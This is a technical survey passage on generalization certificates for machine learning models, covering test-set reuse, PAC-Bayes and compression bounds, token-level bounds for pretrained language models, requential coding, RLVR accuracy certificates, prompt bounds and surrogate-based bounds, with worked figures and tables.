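The test-set bound assumes that nobody chose the network by looking at the test set. A developer who tests k networks, all fixed beforehand, and reports the best one must replace ln(1/δ) with ln(k/δ), as in the list bound. For a thousand networks, this adds only 6.9 nats. The necessary correction can be much larger if the developer uses each result to decide what to try next.

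Suppose a test set has 10,000 images with yes-or-no labels, and a developer submits 1,000 classifiers that guess at random. By chance, about half of them score slightly above 50%. The developer keeps these, reverses the answers of the others and takes a majority vote. The vote is right on about 60% of the test images, but it still guesses on new ones. The Chernoff bound for a network fixed in advance would put the vote's error at no more than about 41%, when it is actually 50%. A valid bound must allow for all 2^1000 votes that the scores could have produced, which adds 693 nats and raises the limit to about 59%.

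Reuse has done less harm in practice than this example suggests. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but networks that did better on the old test sets also did better on the new ones. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images, not to reuse. A dishonest prover, however, could use the majority-vote attack deliberately.

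PAC-Bayes has an advantage here because the prover may look at S₂ as often as it likes while adjusting Q. The KL term already accounts for that search, and only the choice among priors needs a further correction. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used the certificate itself to choose their settings, and their grid allowed at most 210 priors for each network. Correcting for that choice adds 5.3 nats, which would raise the 1.55% certificate by about 0.1 percentage points. A verifier who can draw a fresh test set after the prover has fixed the network does not need this protection.

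### Limits on how tight a bound can be

People sometimes cite two theorems as evidence against certificates of this kind. Livni and Moran proved in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) that PAC-Bayes can fail on an easy problem. Each classifier in this problem divides a line at one point and labels one side yes and the other no. A few dozen examples are usually enough to learn a good dividing point, whatever the distribution of the data. Yet for any algorithm that learns these classifiers, there is a distribution for which the PAC-Bayes bound is arbitrarily large.

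A simpler version of the argument, in which the prior is fixed before the distribution is known, explains the difficulty. The line contains infinitely many separate intervals, so any prior gives some interval an arbitrarily small probability ε. Suppose all the data fall in that interval, with the correct dividing point in the middle. A dividing point outside the interval is then wrong half the time, so a Q with risk below 25% must put at least half its probability inside. The KL term is therefore at least ½ ln(1/ε) − ln 2, which grows without limit as ε shrinks.

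The argument applies only to a line that can be divided infinitely finely. If a computer stores the dividing point as a 64-bit number, a uniform prior over all 2^64 values adds at most 44 nats to the bound's complexity term. With 50,000 examples and no errors, the bound is then about 0.1%. A learned prior also avoids the problem, because S₁ shows where the data lie. The theorem means that PAC-Bayes with a prior fixed before the sample cannot explain every case of successful learning, but it does not invalidate any bound reported for a particular model.

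In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the population risk for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. They prove that no bound computed only from the training set and the trained model can be uniformly tight in the overparameterized setting, where the family of models is very rich compared with the number of examples. Even if the bound may also depend on the learning algorithm, an algorithm that performs well on certain distributions cannot have a uniformly tight bound in this setting.

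The first result holds for a reason similar to the random-label argument. If a network fits its training set perfectly, the labels of new inputs may agree with its answers or be random. The bound has the same value in both cases, so it cannot be close to the population risk in both.

A PAC-Bayes or compression bound is low for networks that its prior or code favours and high for the rest, so it can be tight in some settings but loose in others. Looseness does not make a bound invalid. If a model has a valid certificate of 20%, its true error is at most 20% at the stated confidence, but it could be 19% or 2%. A plain test on examples not used in training can narrow this down. With 10,000 test images, the measured error is usually within one percentage point of the true error, whatever the distribution and however the network was trained.

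## Bounds for pretrained language models

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to give high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a large collection of text. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a token with probability 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits, or 2.08 nats. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 family of models, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Uniform guessing therefore has a loss of log₂ 50,257 = 15.62 bits per token, and any bound at or above this value is vacuous.

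The Occam bound is difficult to apply to pretrained language models for three reasons. First, the bound requires a loss within a fixed range, but the loss of a language model has no upper limit because the probability it gives a token can be arbitrarily close to zero. Second, the tokens in a text are not independent. For example, "York" is much more likely after "New". Third, the models have hundreds of millions or billions of weights, often many more than there are documents in the training data.

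### Whole documents as examples

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives the first nonvacuous bounds for pretrained language models. It treats each document as one example, scored by the average loss over its tokens, so tokens within a document need not be independent. The documents came from OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training set with about nine billion tokens in roughly eight million web pages. The bounds still assume that the documents are independent of each other. That depends on how they were drawn, not on how similar they are, and nobody drew these pages at random from a population of web pages.

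To limit the loss, they used prediction smoothing, which mixes the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the V tokens of the vocabulary:

p(token) = (1 − α)·p_model(token) + α/V.

After smoothing, every token has probability at least α/V. With α = 0.1, the loss on any token is at most 18.9 bits, and smoothing raises that loss by at most 0.15 bits. The loss has a range of width Δ = log₂(1 + (1 − α)V/α), here 18.8 bits, so the Occam bound applies once we multiply its added term by Δ. A smaller α distorts the predictions less but widens the range. The prover can choose α from a list of eight values after training, which adds three bits to the code.

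The certificate for the loss then covers the smoothed model but not the original. The original is better for generating text, because at α = 0.1 the smoothed model would draw about one token in ten at random from the whole vocabulary. The top-k error, the share of tokens that are not among the model's k most probable guesses, avoids this problem because it is always between 0 and 1 and smoothing does not change the ranking of the tokens.

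To address the third obstacle, Lotfi and colleagues combined two ways of training with few adjustable numbers in a method they call SubLoRA. The first, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a weight matrix at its starting value and adds the product of two thin matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix and thin matrices of rank 4, this reduces the adjustable numbers from 589,824 to 6,144. The second, as in the random-subspace method for image networks, uses a fixed random projection to generate the entries of all the thin matrices from a single vector of d numbers. The code describes only the d numbers, rounded to 11 or 17 levels, and a few settings.

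For the larger models d was 25,000 or 50,000, so the numbers take up at most about 25 KB. With eight million documents and α = 0.1, a code of that size adds about 1.8 bits to the bound. Computing the training loss exactly would have taken eight GPUs three days. Lotfi and colleagues instead estimated it from 10,000 randomly chosen documents, which took 45 minutes on one GPU and added about 0.2 bits to the bound to allow for sampling error.

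| Weights | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Bound on top-1 error (%) | Bound on top-100 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 12.12 | 96.41 | 58.34 |
| 354 million | 11.96 | 95.99 | 58.40 |
| 458 million | 11.95 | 96.69 | 58.49 |
| 773 million | 12.10 | 96.17 | 59.25 |
| 849 million | 12.01 | 96.51 | 58.89 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 99.99 | 99.80 |

For the smallest model, LoRA alone gave 13.09 bits and the random subspace alone gave 14.59. Quantising the weights of an ordinary trained model, without either method, gave 70.76 bits.

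In the table, multiplying the number of weights by seven hardly changed the bound. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that larger models have better bounds, but the table supports this only weakly, because the differences in loss are small and every larger model has a slightly worse bound on the top-100 error. They also tried fewer settings for the larger models, which may have made those bounds worse.

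The compression badly damaged the certified model, which often wrote ungrammatical text. Its loss on validation text was 10.53 bits per token, equivalent to guessing evenly among about 1,500 tokens. An ordinary model of the same architecture had a loss of 4.35 bits per token, equivalent to guessing among about 20.

### Tokens as examples

OpenWebText has about a thousand times as many tokens as documents, so a bound that counted tokens instead of documents could stay nonvacuous with a much longer code for the model. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) proved such a bound without assuming that tokens are independent.

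Suppose someone fixes the model in advance and reads through the corpus one token at a time. Before each token, the text so far determines a probability distribution for what comes next, and therefore an expected loss for the model. Let Zᵢ be this expected loss minus the loss on the token that actually appears. Whatever the earlier text was, Zᵢ has a mean of zero. The running total of the Zᵢ is a martingale, like the winnings of a gambler who plays a fair game and may use earlier results to choose the next stake. Azuma's inequality limits how far such a total can drift, and it gives the same formula as Hoeffding's inequality does for independent scores. The union bound over all codewords works as before. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every model h in the code at once,

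(1/m) Σᵢ E[loss on Xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁] ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √( (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ),

where m is the number of tokens. Each token can have its own smoothing level, in which case Δ is the root mean square of the ranges. Lotfi and colleagues added a small component to the model that chooses the level from the preceding text, and this lowered the bound noticeably.

The left-hand side of the bound is the loss we would expect if we redrew each token of the training text while leaving the text before it unchanged, rather than the expected loss on new documents. Lotfi and colleagues state that the bound does not cover contexts that differ from those in the training data.

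For example, in a language where the preceding text always determines the next token, redrawing a token would give the same token again. The left-hand side would then equal the training loss for every model, including one that has memorised the corpus and fails on every new document. The bound would be correct but would give no information about generalization.

Real text is less predictable. Lotfi and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights, to estimate the next-token distribution in many contexts, and found that it was often spread over many tokens. A model that had memorised only one continuation would do badly in those contexts. They also estimated the left-hand side of the bound for GPT-2 models of different sizes, using LLaMA2-7B to redraw the tokens. These estimates had correlations of 97.9% with accuracy and 99.1% with perplexity (a measure of prediction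 loss) on other tasks.

This is weak evidence, because there were only four models and they improved steadily with size, so almost any quantity that falls with size would correlate well. The contexts also came from a different dataset from GPT-2's training data, so the comparison does not test contexts a model has memorised. A more convincing application is antibody design, where biologists start from known sequences and look for mutations. For a model with 94 million weights and a vocabulary of 29 tokens, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of 1.62 bits, compared with 4.86 for uniform guessing.

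### Milder compression, up to 70 billion weights

Severe compression no longer gives the best bound when the sample is nine billion tokens rather than eight million documents. On OpenWebText, the token-level bound for a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights was 10.44 bits with an improved SubLoRA and 7.65 bits with Monarch matrices, which build each weight matrix from two block-diagonal ones and have far more free parameters. Quantising the published GPT-2 weights alone gave 7.61 bits, and the quantised model still wrote fluent text. The two larger GPT-2 models had bounds of 8.50 and 10.47 bits.

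Lotfi and colleagues took publicly available LLaMA models that others had quantised to 2, 3 or 4 bits per weight, compressed the files with gzip and measured the loss on Amber, a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. The LLaMA vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so uniform guessing has a loss of 14.97 bits. The table gives their bounds for LLaMA2 in bits per token, with the bound on top-1 error in percent in the last column.

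| Model | 2 bits per weight | 3 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight | Top-1 error, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 4.35 | 4.49 | 47.55 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.52 | 4.76 | 4.96 | 47.85 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.14 | 6.77 | 7.33 | 56.24 |

(The main text of the paper gives 6.39 for the 70B model. This is almost exactly the figure that the full results give for its chat version, so 6.14 is probably the right one.)

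At 2 bits per weight, the 70B model takes about 17.5 GB before gzip. Its code adds 3 to 4 bits per token to the bound, compared with about 1 bit for the 7B model. The bounds therefore get worse with size, although the larger models had a lower training loss. The versions Meta fine-tuned for conversation have worse bounds than the base models in every case, because the bound measures how well a model predicts text like that in Amber, not how useful its answers are.

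Lotfi and colleagues don't know whether Meta trained LLaMA on the text in Amber. The bound is valid either way, because the code describes the entire model and the theorem allows the model to depend on the data. But the large penalty is only necessary if the model may have seen that text. For a model fixed before anyone drew the test text, a plain test on 10,000 tokens would add a penalty of about 0.2 bits. If the tokens came from separate new documents, the result would also cover new contexts.

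### A penalty that shrinks in proportion to the code

The square root in the Occam bound is wasteful when the losses vary little. Inverting the binary kl solves this problem for error rates, and Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, found a counterpart for token losses. With probability at least 1 − δ, some smoothed version of the model satisfies

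R ≤ R̂ + C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C, with C = [L(h) ln 2 + ln(|K|/δ)] / D.

All losses are now in nats. D is the number of training tokens, so C is essentially the length of the code in nats per training token. R is still the average over training contexts, as in the martingale bound. The term √2·√C accounts for smoothing. Σ measures how much the losses vary, and K is a grid of numbers over which the prover optimises Σ. With a thousand values in the grid and billions of tokens, ln(|K|/δ)/D is negligible. When R̂ is the training loss of the unquantised model, the bound must also include any loss added by quantisation.

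Calculating the variance would normally require the true expected loss at each token, which is unknown. Finzi and colleagues proved that any prediction of the loss can replace it, provided that the prediction depends only on the preceding text. They use the average loss the model would have if its own probabilities were correct. If the actual losses stay close to these predictions, Σ is small and the main penalty is proportional to C instead of √C.

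For a given amount of computation, a widely used rule from 2022 recommends about 20 training tokens per weight. The table shows the penalties under this rule for V = 50,257. It uses Σ = 0.3, which is close to the value Finzi and colleagues measured for their larger models.

| Term (nats per token) | 4 bits per weight | 1 bit per weight |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.139 | 0.035 |
| C ln V | 1.50 | 0.38 |
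| √(2C) | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Σ√C | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Total penalty | 2.14 | 0.69 |

The earlier formula with α = 0.1 would give a penalty of about 3.4 nats at 4 bits per weight. Uniform guessing has a loss of 10.8 nats and a good model has about 2, so even the improved bound at 4 bits is about twice the training loss. This bound uses a smoothing level of about C/(1 + C), or 12%. For the 2-bit LLaMA2-7B on Amber, with more than 170 tokens per weight, the same formula would cut the penalty from about 1 bit to about 0.35 bits, and for the 70B model to about 1.9 bits.

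Finzi and colleagues evaluated their bound on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They chose versions trained on about 20 tokens per weight and quantised them to 4 bits. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because it could not be quantised successfully. For the others, the bound fell as the models grew, roughly in step with the training loss. But the two largest penalties, C ln V and √(2C), stayed the same, because a code with 4 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight has the same C at every size. Showing that the whole penalty shrinks with scale would require a code that grows more slowly than the number of weights.

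### Coding the training data instead of the weights

A decoder can also rebuild a model by repeating its training. In prequential coding, the prover and the decoder start with identical untrained models. The prover encodes the first batch of training data using the model's current probabilities, which takes as many bits as the model's total loss on that batch. The decoder recovers the batch, and both parties train on it in exactly the same way, so their models remain identical. They repeat this until training ends. The total code length is the area under the training-loss curve, however many weights the model has.

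This code is valid, but it includes the entire training set. C is then the average loss during training. If that loss is 3 nats per token, the term C ln V is about 32 nats, three times the loss of uniform guessing. Most of the code's bits record which of several plausible words the text contained, and the model retains little of that information.

Finzi and colleagues therefore subtracted the bits needed to encode the same data with the final model. The remainder grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights and would fall below 4 bits per weight at between 20 and 30 billion weights. But no decoder can rebuild the model from the remainder, so it is only an estimate of the information in the model and cannot support a certificate.

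Requential coding, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in July 2026, gives a valid code. It uses two models, a teacher and a student. The teacher trains on real data and is not included in the code. The code describes the student, which trains only on text that it generated itself and that the teacher helped select.

1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches, using pseudorandom numbers from a seed that both parties know.
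2. The encoder compares the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the candidates and accepts one, by a rule that makes the accepted batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
3. The encoder writes down the number of the accepted candidate.
4. The student trains on that batch.

The decoder has the same student and seed, so it can regenerate the accepted batch from its number and take the same training step. It doesn't need to produce the other candidates. The simplest acceptance rule is rejection sampling. Let Q be the teacher's distribution over batches, P the student's, and R the largest value of Q(y)/P(y). The encoder accepts a candidate y with probability Q(y)/(R·P(y)), and otherwise moves to the next.

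With a more efficient rule, the expected length of the code over all steps t is at most

Σₜ [ KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ)) + 5.21 ] bits,

where the divergence is also in bits. If a batch is a thousand times as likely under the teacher as under the student, the encoder has to look through about a thousand candidates to find one like it, and a number of that size takes about ten bits to write. If the two models agree, the first candidate will do, and the step costs only a few bits. Unpredictable words therefore add almost nothing to the code, because the student's random numbers supply them. The code only pays for what the teacher knows and the student does not.

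Qiu and colleagues shortened the code further by averaging the teacher's recent weights, which removed noise that the student would otherwise be trained to follow. They also periodically reset the teacher to the student's state and trained it on real data until it returned to its previous loss. The student is not updated during this retraining, so the retraining adds nothing to the code.

### Results against 4-bit quantisation

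For models with 100 million weights, the requential code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the prequential code. At 20 tokens per weight, the requential code used about 1 bit per weight. Larger models also had shorter codes at the same loss, which is impossible for a code that uses a fixed number of bits per weight.

Qiu and colleagues used these lengths in the bound of Finzi and colleagues. For comparison, they computed the bound for 4-bit quantisation, generously assuming that rounding the weights does no harm. At 20 tokens per weight, the requential bound was lower, and it improved as the models grew to a billion weights. The quantisation bound was competitive only for small models trained on many more tokens.

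The only exact penalty they report is 0.26 nats, for a model with 247 million weights that predicts single characters from an alphabet of 96. Guessing uniformly among those characters gives a loss of 4.56 nats. A 4-bit code for the model would have a penalty of at least 1.16 nats.

The code also gets longer as a model memorises its training data. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the code grew faster than the training loss fell, and the bound was lowest after about one pass over the data. Quantisation at a fixed number of bits does not reflect memorisation, because the file size stays the same however long training lasts.

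The code length per weight fell as a power law in the number of weights. If this trend continues, the penalty will eventually vanish, but the largest model tested had only a billion weights. Like the martingale bound, the theorem that Qiu and colleagues use covers only the contexts in the training text, although they describe the result as a bound on the student's risk on real test data.

### What a requential certificate would cost

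To write the code, the encoder has to search through about 2^KL candidates at each step. At 1 bit per weight and 20 tokens per weight, the divergence averages 0.05 bits per token. A batch of half a million tokens then has a divergence of about 26,000 bits, and no computer could search through 2^26,000 candidates.

The encoder can divide each batch into smaller blocks, but each block adds overhead to the code. The table shows the results of Qiu and colleagues' formulas for this example, assuming that the divergence is spread evenly over training.

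| Tokens per block | Divergence per block (bits) | Code length (bits per weight) | Encoding time (multiples of ordinary training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 3.1 | 23 |
| 200 | 10 | 2.2 | 690 |
| 400 | 20 | 1.7 | 700,000 |

With the shortest blocks, writing the code might be feasible, but most of the advantage over 4-bit quantisation is gone.

Qiu and colleagues calculated the code's length without constructing the code. They drew each batch directly from the teacher, trained the student on it and added up the divergences. This takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training. They prove that a code of about the calculated length exists for a student trained this way. For a run with 100 million weights, they estimate a 99% probability that the code's actual length would exceed the calculated length by less than 1%.

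This is enough for a study of why models generalize, but not for a verifier who distrusts the prover. The proof assumes the prover drew every batch from the teacher at random. A dishonest prover could draw many batches and keep those that push the student towards memorizing the training set. This selection would add information to the student that the calculated length does not include. The cheating would fail if the prover had to send the written code, because the bound holds for every student the decoder can produce.

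A verifier who has the code must still decode it by regenerating every accepted batch and training the student on it, which takes about as much computation as training the model in the first place. Both parties must also carry out these steps identically, since a small numerical difference could change all the later batches. A quantised file is a longer code but takes far less computation to check, because the verifier can unpack it without any training and measure the training loss on a random subsample.

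As with other compression bounds, the guarantee covers only the model that the decoder produces, here the student. A company could use a model it has already trained as the teacher, but it would have to deploy the student for the guarantee to apply. Companies already often train models on another model's output, so deploying the student may be less of a sacrifice than deploying a heavily compressed image network.

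### How low the nonvacuous bar is

Uniform guessing uses no information about language, not even how common each token is. Lotfi and colleagues also computed token-level bounds for Markov chains, which are tables of how often each token follows the one or more tokens before it. A chain of order 0 uses only the overall frequency of each token. The table compares these bounds with those for GPT-2 models on OpenWebText. The last column gives the number of tokens among which uniform guessing would have the same loss.

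| Predictor | Bits per token | Equivalent number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 50,257 |
| GPT-2 with SubLoRA, 124 million weights, document-level bound | 12.12 | 4,450 |
| Token frequencies, bound | 11.3 | 2,500 |
| Frequencies given the previous token, bound | 10.5 | 1,450 |
| Quantised GPT-2, 774 million weights, bound | 10.47 | 1,420 |
| Quantised GPT-2, 124 million weights, bound | 7.61 | 195 |
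| Ordinary GPT-2, 124 million weights, measured validation loss | 4.35 | 20 |

The token-level bounds can be compared with each other, but not strictly with the document-level figure, which concerns new documents and is based on a much smaller sample. The token-level bound for the GPT-2 model with 774 million weights is no better than the one for a table of token pairs. A bound for a large model can therefore be nonvacuous without guaranteeing anything more than simple counting would.

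In their document-level work, Lotfi and colleagues also trained models on text whose tokens they had randomly shuffled within each sequence. These models could not learn grammar or word order, but their bounds on the loss and the top-100 error were nonvacuous.

The bound of 7.61 bits guarantees more than counting can. Markov chains that use the previous two or four tokens have bounds of 15.3 and 22.4 bits, because their tables become too large. But when Lotfi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model that used only the previous four tokens, its bound was 7.9 bits, compared with 7.6 for a model that used up to 1,024. A model limited to four tokens of context can therefore achieve almost everything the bound guarantees about GPT-2.

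## Bounds for fine-tuned models, prompts and stand-in models

Fine-tuned language models are easier to certify than pretrained ones. As with transfer learning for image networks, the decoder can contain the published weights, so the code describes only what fine-tuning changed. Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with four billion weights, takes about 8 GB at 16 bits per weight, but a useful adaptation of it can fit in less than 1 KB.

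### When the base model has already seen the sample

The base model can serve as the prior only if it is independent of the sample S on which the prover evaluates the bound. Suppose S consists of 1,000 exam questions and the base model memorised their answers during pretraining. The prover can submit the base model unchanged, which takes almost no bits to encode and makes no errors on S. At δ = 0.05, the bound on the model's error is 0.3%, even if the model gets half of all new questions wrong. The memorised answers are again a lookup table, but they are stored in the decoder, which the bound does not count.

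Partial leaks do less damage. If at most 10% of the examples leaked, at random, the remaining 90% are still a valid sample. With a training error of 20%, the error on these clean examples is at most about 22%, and the penalty grows slightly because the sample is smaller. But a verifier can rarely establish such a limit on leaks, because most developers do not publish their pretraining data. Examples created after the base model's release are safer.

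### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful answers more likely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) reports the first nonvacuous bounds for models with billions of weights trained this way. Its certificates are lower limits on accuracy, so higher is better.

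A language model chooses its tokens at random, so it can answer the same problem in many ways, with probabilities that depend on the model. The Gumbel-max trick separates the randomness from the model. The model gives each token v in the vocabulary a score ℓ_v, and a temperature τ controls how random the choice is. Instead of drawing a token from the resulting probabilities, we can add independent noise ξ_v to each score and take the highest total:

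token = the v that maximises ℓ_v/τ + ξ_v.

If each ξ_v is −ln(−ln u), with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, every token comes out with exactly the right probability. The whole answer is now a fixed function of the problem, the noise and the model. Because the noise has the same distribution for every model, the union bound over all codewords works as before. Let A(h) be the accuracy of model h on new problems and Â(h) its average accuracy on m training problems, with n answers to each. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all h at once,

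A(h) ≥ Â(h) − (1 + 1/√n) √( (L(h) ln 2 + 2 ln L(h) + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

The term 2 ln L(h) comes from making the code prefix-free. The factor 1 + 1/√n accounts for the randomness of the answers, and with 64 answers per problem it raises the penalty by an eighth. The prover can avoid most of that increase by drawing fresh answers after fixing the model. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the error from random answers for that one model, and this bound does not depend on the code length.

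With 500,000 problems and a penalty of about 10 points, the code can take up only a few kilobytes, according to *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026), a blog post about this work. That is less than a five-hundredth of the smallest standard LoRA adapter for a model of this size. Reinforcement learning works poorly with so few trainable parameters, because a reward gives only one piece of feedback per answer. Zhu and colleagues therefore train in three stages, which they call Progressive RLVR.

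1. They train a teacher, which is Qwen3.5-4B with a large LoRA adapter, by ordinary RLVR.
2. A student with the same base model writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every token. It uses TinyLoRA, which adjusts each of 249 weight matrices through only 16 numbers. Fixed random matrices and the base weights determine the rest of the change.
3. They round the student's 3,984 numbers to five levels and compress the result.

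As in requential coding, the bound does not count the teacher. Training the small adapter directly by RLVR, without the teacher, lowered the bound by 15% on average.

### What the RLVR certificates guarantee

Zhu and colleagues report that their bounds exceed the base model's accuracy by 9–51%, meaning percentage points. When they repeated the calculation for Text-to-SQL, where the model translates questions into database queries, the base model's accuracy was 4%, the certificate was 56% and the student's accuracy was 64%. The certificate therefore exceeds the base model's accuracy by 52 points, or 1,300% in relative terms.

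The penalties in the table follow from the published code lengths at δ = 0.05 and include 2.2 points for measuring accuracy on only 4,096 of the problems. The base accuracies come from a comparison across domains. For the first three domains, the last column adds the smallest reported gain, 9 points, to the base accuracy, so the actual certificates may be higher.

| Domain | Problems | Code (bits) | Penalty (points) | Base accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
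|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 | 25 | at least 34 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 | 31 | at least 40 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 | 38 | at least 47 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 | 4 | about 55 |

These guarantees are much stronger than the bounds for pretraining, but a plain test would have given better ones. Each training run used at most 12,800 problems (200 steps of 64), so most of the problems played no part in training, even allowing for several runs to choose the learning rate. For a model tested on 4,096 unused problems, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit only 1.9 points below the measured accuracy. The inequality would also apply to the teachers, which are more accurate than the students, since the students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. Zhu and colleagues use this kind of test to certify students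 outside the domain the students were trained on. On general knowledge, the certified accuracy of the student trained on mathematics is 26 points above the base model's.

The Text-to-SQL result also depends on what counts as an example. Its 2.5 million questions concern only 16,583 databases, so the certificate covers new questions about the same databases. A guarantee for new databases would have to count each database as one example, which would raise the main part of the penalty from 3 points to about 41.

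Contamination is a more serious concern, because the problems come from public collections, including MMLU and ARC, two widely used sets of exam questions that are years older than Qwen3.5. Zhu and colleagues treat the base model as fixed in advance and do not discuss whether its pretraining data included these problems. The base model's low accuracy does not rule this out, because a few thousand bits of fine-tuning might bring out answers the model had already stored. Until someone repeats the calculation with newer problems, the certificates depend on the unchecked assumption that the base model had not seen these ones.

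### Optimised prompts

A developer can leave the weights unchanged and search for a better prompt, the written instruction the model receives with each input. The hypotheses are then prompts, and another language model can supply the prior P by assigning each one a probability. A prompt p adds −ln P(p) nats to the bound's complexity term, so short, natural instructions add little. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* reports that earlier work by Akinwande and colleagues (2023) obtained bounds within a few percentage points of the test error this way, but only with thousands of examples.

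Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, used 160 examples to compute error bounds for prompts that detect hate speech in online comments with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They made the prior more informative by first telling the language model that the text to come would be a prompt for hate speech detection. An automatic search that minimised the bound then selected "Is this hate speech?", which takes 17.4 nats, or about 25 bits, to encode under this prior. Its training error was 13.1%, its test error 11.2% and its bound 46.8%, at 90% confidence. Without the introductory text, the best bound with 160 examples was 73.4%.

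A search for training accuracy alone found a much longer prompt, with a complexity of 83.3 nats. It had a lower training error (8.7%) but a higher test error (14.1%). This might be overfitting, although Madras and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals for all their test errors overlap.

The 46.8% bound is looser than necessary, since inverting the binary kl gives 37%. It matches the relaxation a + K + √(2aK), but the formula printed in the paper has 2K in place of K and would give 61%. A bound for a prompt written in advance needs no prior. The handwritten prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" made eight errors on 40 examples (a sample size inferred from its published bound), which gives a binomial tail bound of about 30%. Its test error was 14.5%, so the search improved the prompt only slightly and made its certificate worse.

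### Merged models

Kim and colleagues, whose image networks were discussed earlier, also merged versions of Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, using 100 examples for each of 15 reasoning tasks. All 15 error bounds were below 100%, which is their criterion for nonvacuous. But seven of the tasks have only two possible answers, and on four of these the bound was above 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

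The table shows the other three. Kim and colleagues compare the merged model with the original Mistral-7B, but they calculate the original's bound using the PAC-Bayes formula with a KL term of zero. The original was fixed before the sample was drawn, so the tighter binomial tail bound applies. The table gives this bound at the same 97.5% confidence, a level inferred from the published figures. All figures are error rates in percent.

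| Task | Original, training error | Original, published bound | Original, binomial tail bound | Merged, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbaton (order of adjectives) | 21 | 40.2 | 30 | 35.7 |
| Boolean expressions | 19 | 37.9 | 28 | 36.8 |
| Sports understanding | 27 | 47.0 | 37 | 42.9 |

The original model has the better certificate on these tasks, but merging helps where the original does badly. On film recommendations, for example, the merged model's bound was 54.3%, compared with a binomial tail bound of 59% for the original.

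### Certifying a model through a surrogate

A second measurement can extend the certificate of a compressed or randomised network to the original. Let f be the model of interest and g a simpler surrogate with a certificate of its own. Whenever f is wrong, either g is wrong too or the two models give different answers, so

R(f) ≤ R(g) + Pr[f ≠ g].

The last term is the probability that the models disagree on a new input. The verifier can estimate it without labels by counting disagreements on a sample of inputs and applying the binomial tail bound. The sample must be freshly drawn from D and not used in training either model. Nagarajan and Kolter's result does not rule this out, because the method tests one pair of models on new data rather than requiring a guarantee for a whole family of models.

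Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, tested this on a convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10. For each network, they measured disagreement on roughly 10,000 held-out images, which were 20% of the training images left after a validation split. The table shows their bounds on the target's error, in percent, for different surrogates at 99% confidence.

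| Surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest | 1.8 | 17.4 |
| Network rebuilt from selected training examples | 3.9 | 57.1 |
| Compressed network | 3.5 | 35.1 |
| Network with random weights (PAC-Bayes) | 4.8 | 28.1 |
| Target's measured test error | 0.5 | 5.8 |

A bound based on the size of the target's own weights came to about 10^21 percent on CIFAR-10, so the new bounds are much tighter for an unmodified network. But the best surrogate gets its certificate from a plain test, and the compressed surrogate's certificate is close to a plain test too. The compressed surrogate first trained on half of the CIFAR-10 training data, and the code for its later changes takes up only 0.03 KB because those changes hardly improved it.

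A surrogate g that is much less accurate than the target f can't give a tight bound. The difference in their error rates comes only from inputs on which they disagree, so Pr[f ≠ g] is at least R(g) − R(f). The compressed CIFAR-10 surrogate had a test error of 15.0%, about 9 points higher than the target's, so the two models disagree on at least about 9% of inputs. The bound adds this disagreement to the surrogate's error, so it could not fall below about 24%, even with unlimited data.

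This method makes sense when unlabelled inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive. The target can then train on every labelled example, including those that test the surrogate. But if the CIFAR-10 target made six errors on just 100 freshly labelled images, the binomial tail bound would be about 14%, already lower than the best surrogate bound. With labels for all 9,000 images in the disagreement set, the bound would be about 6.5%.

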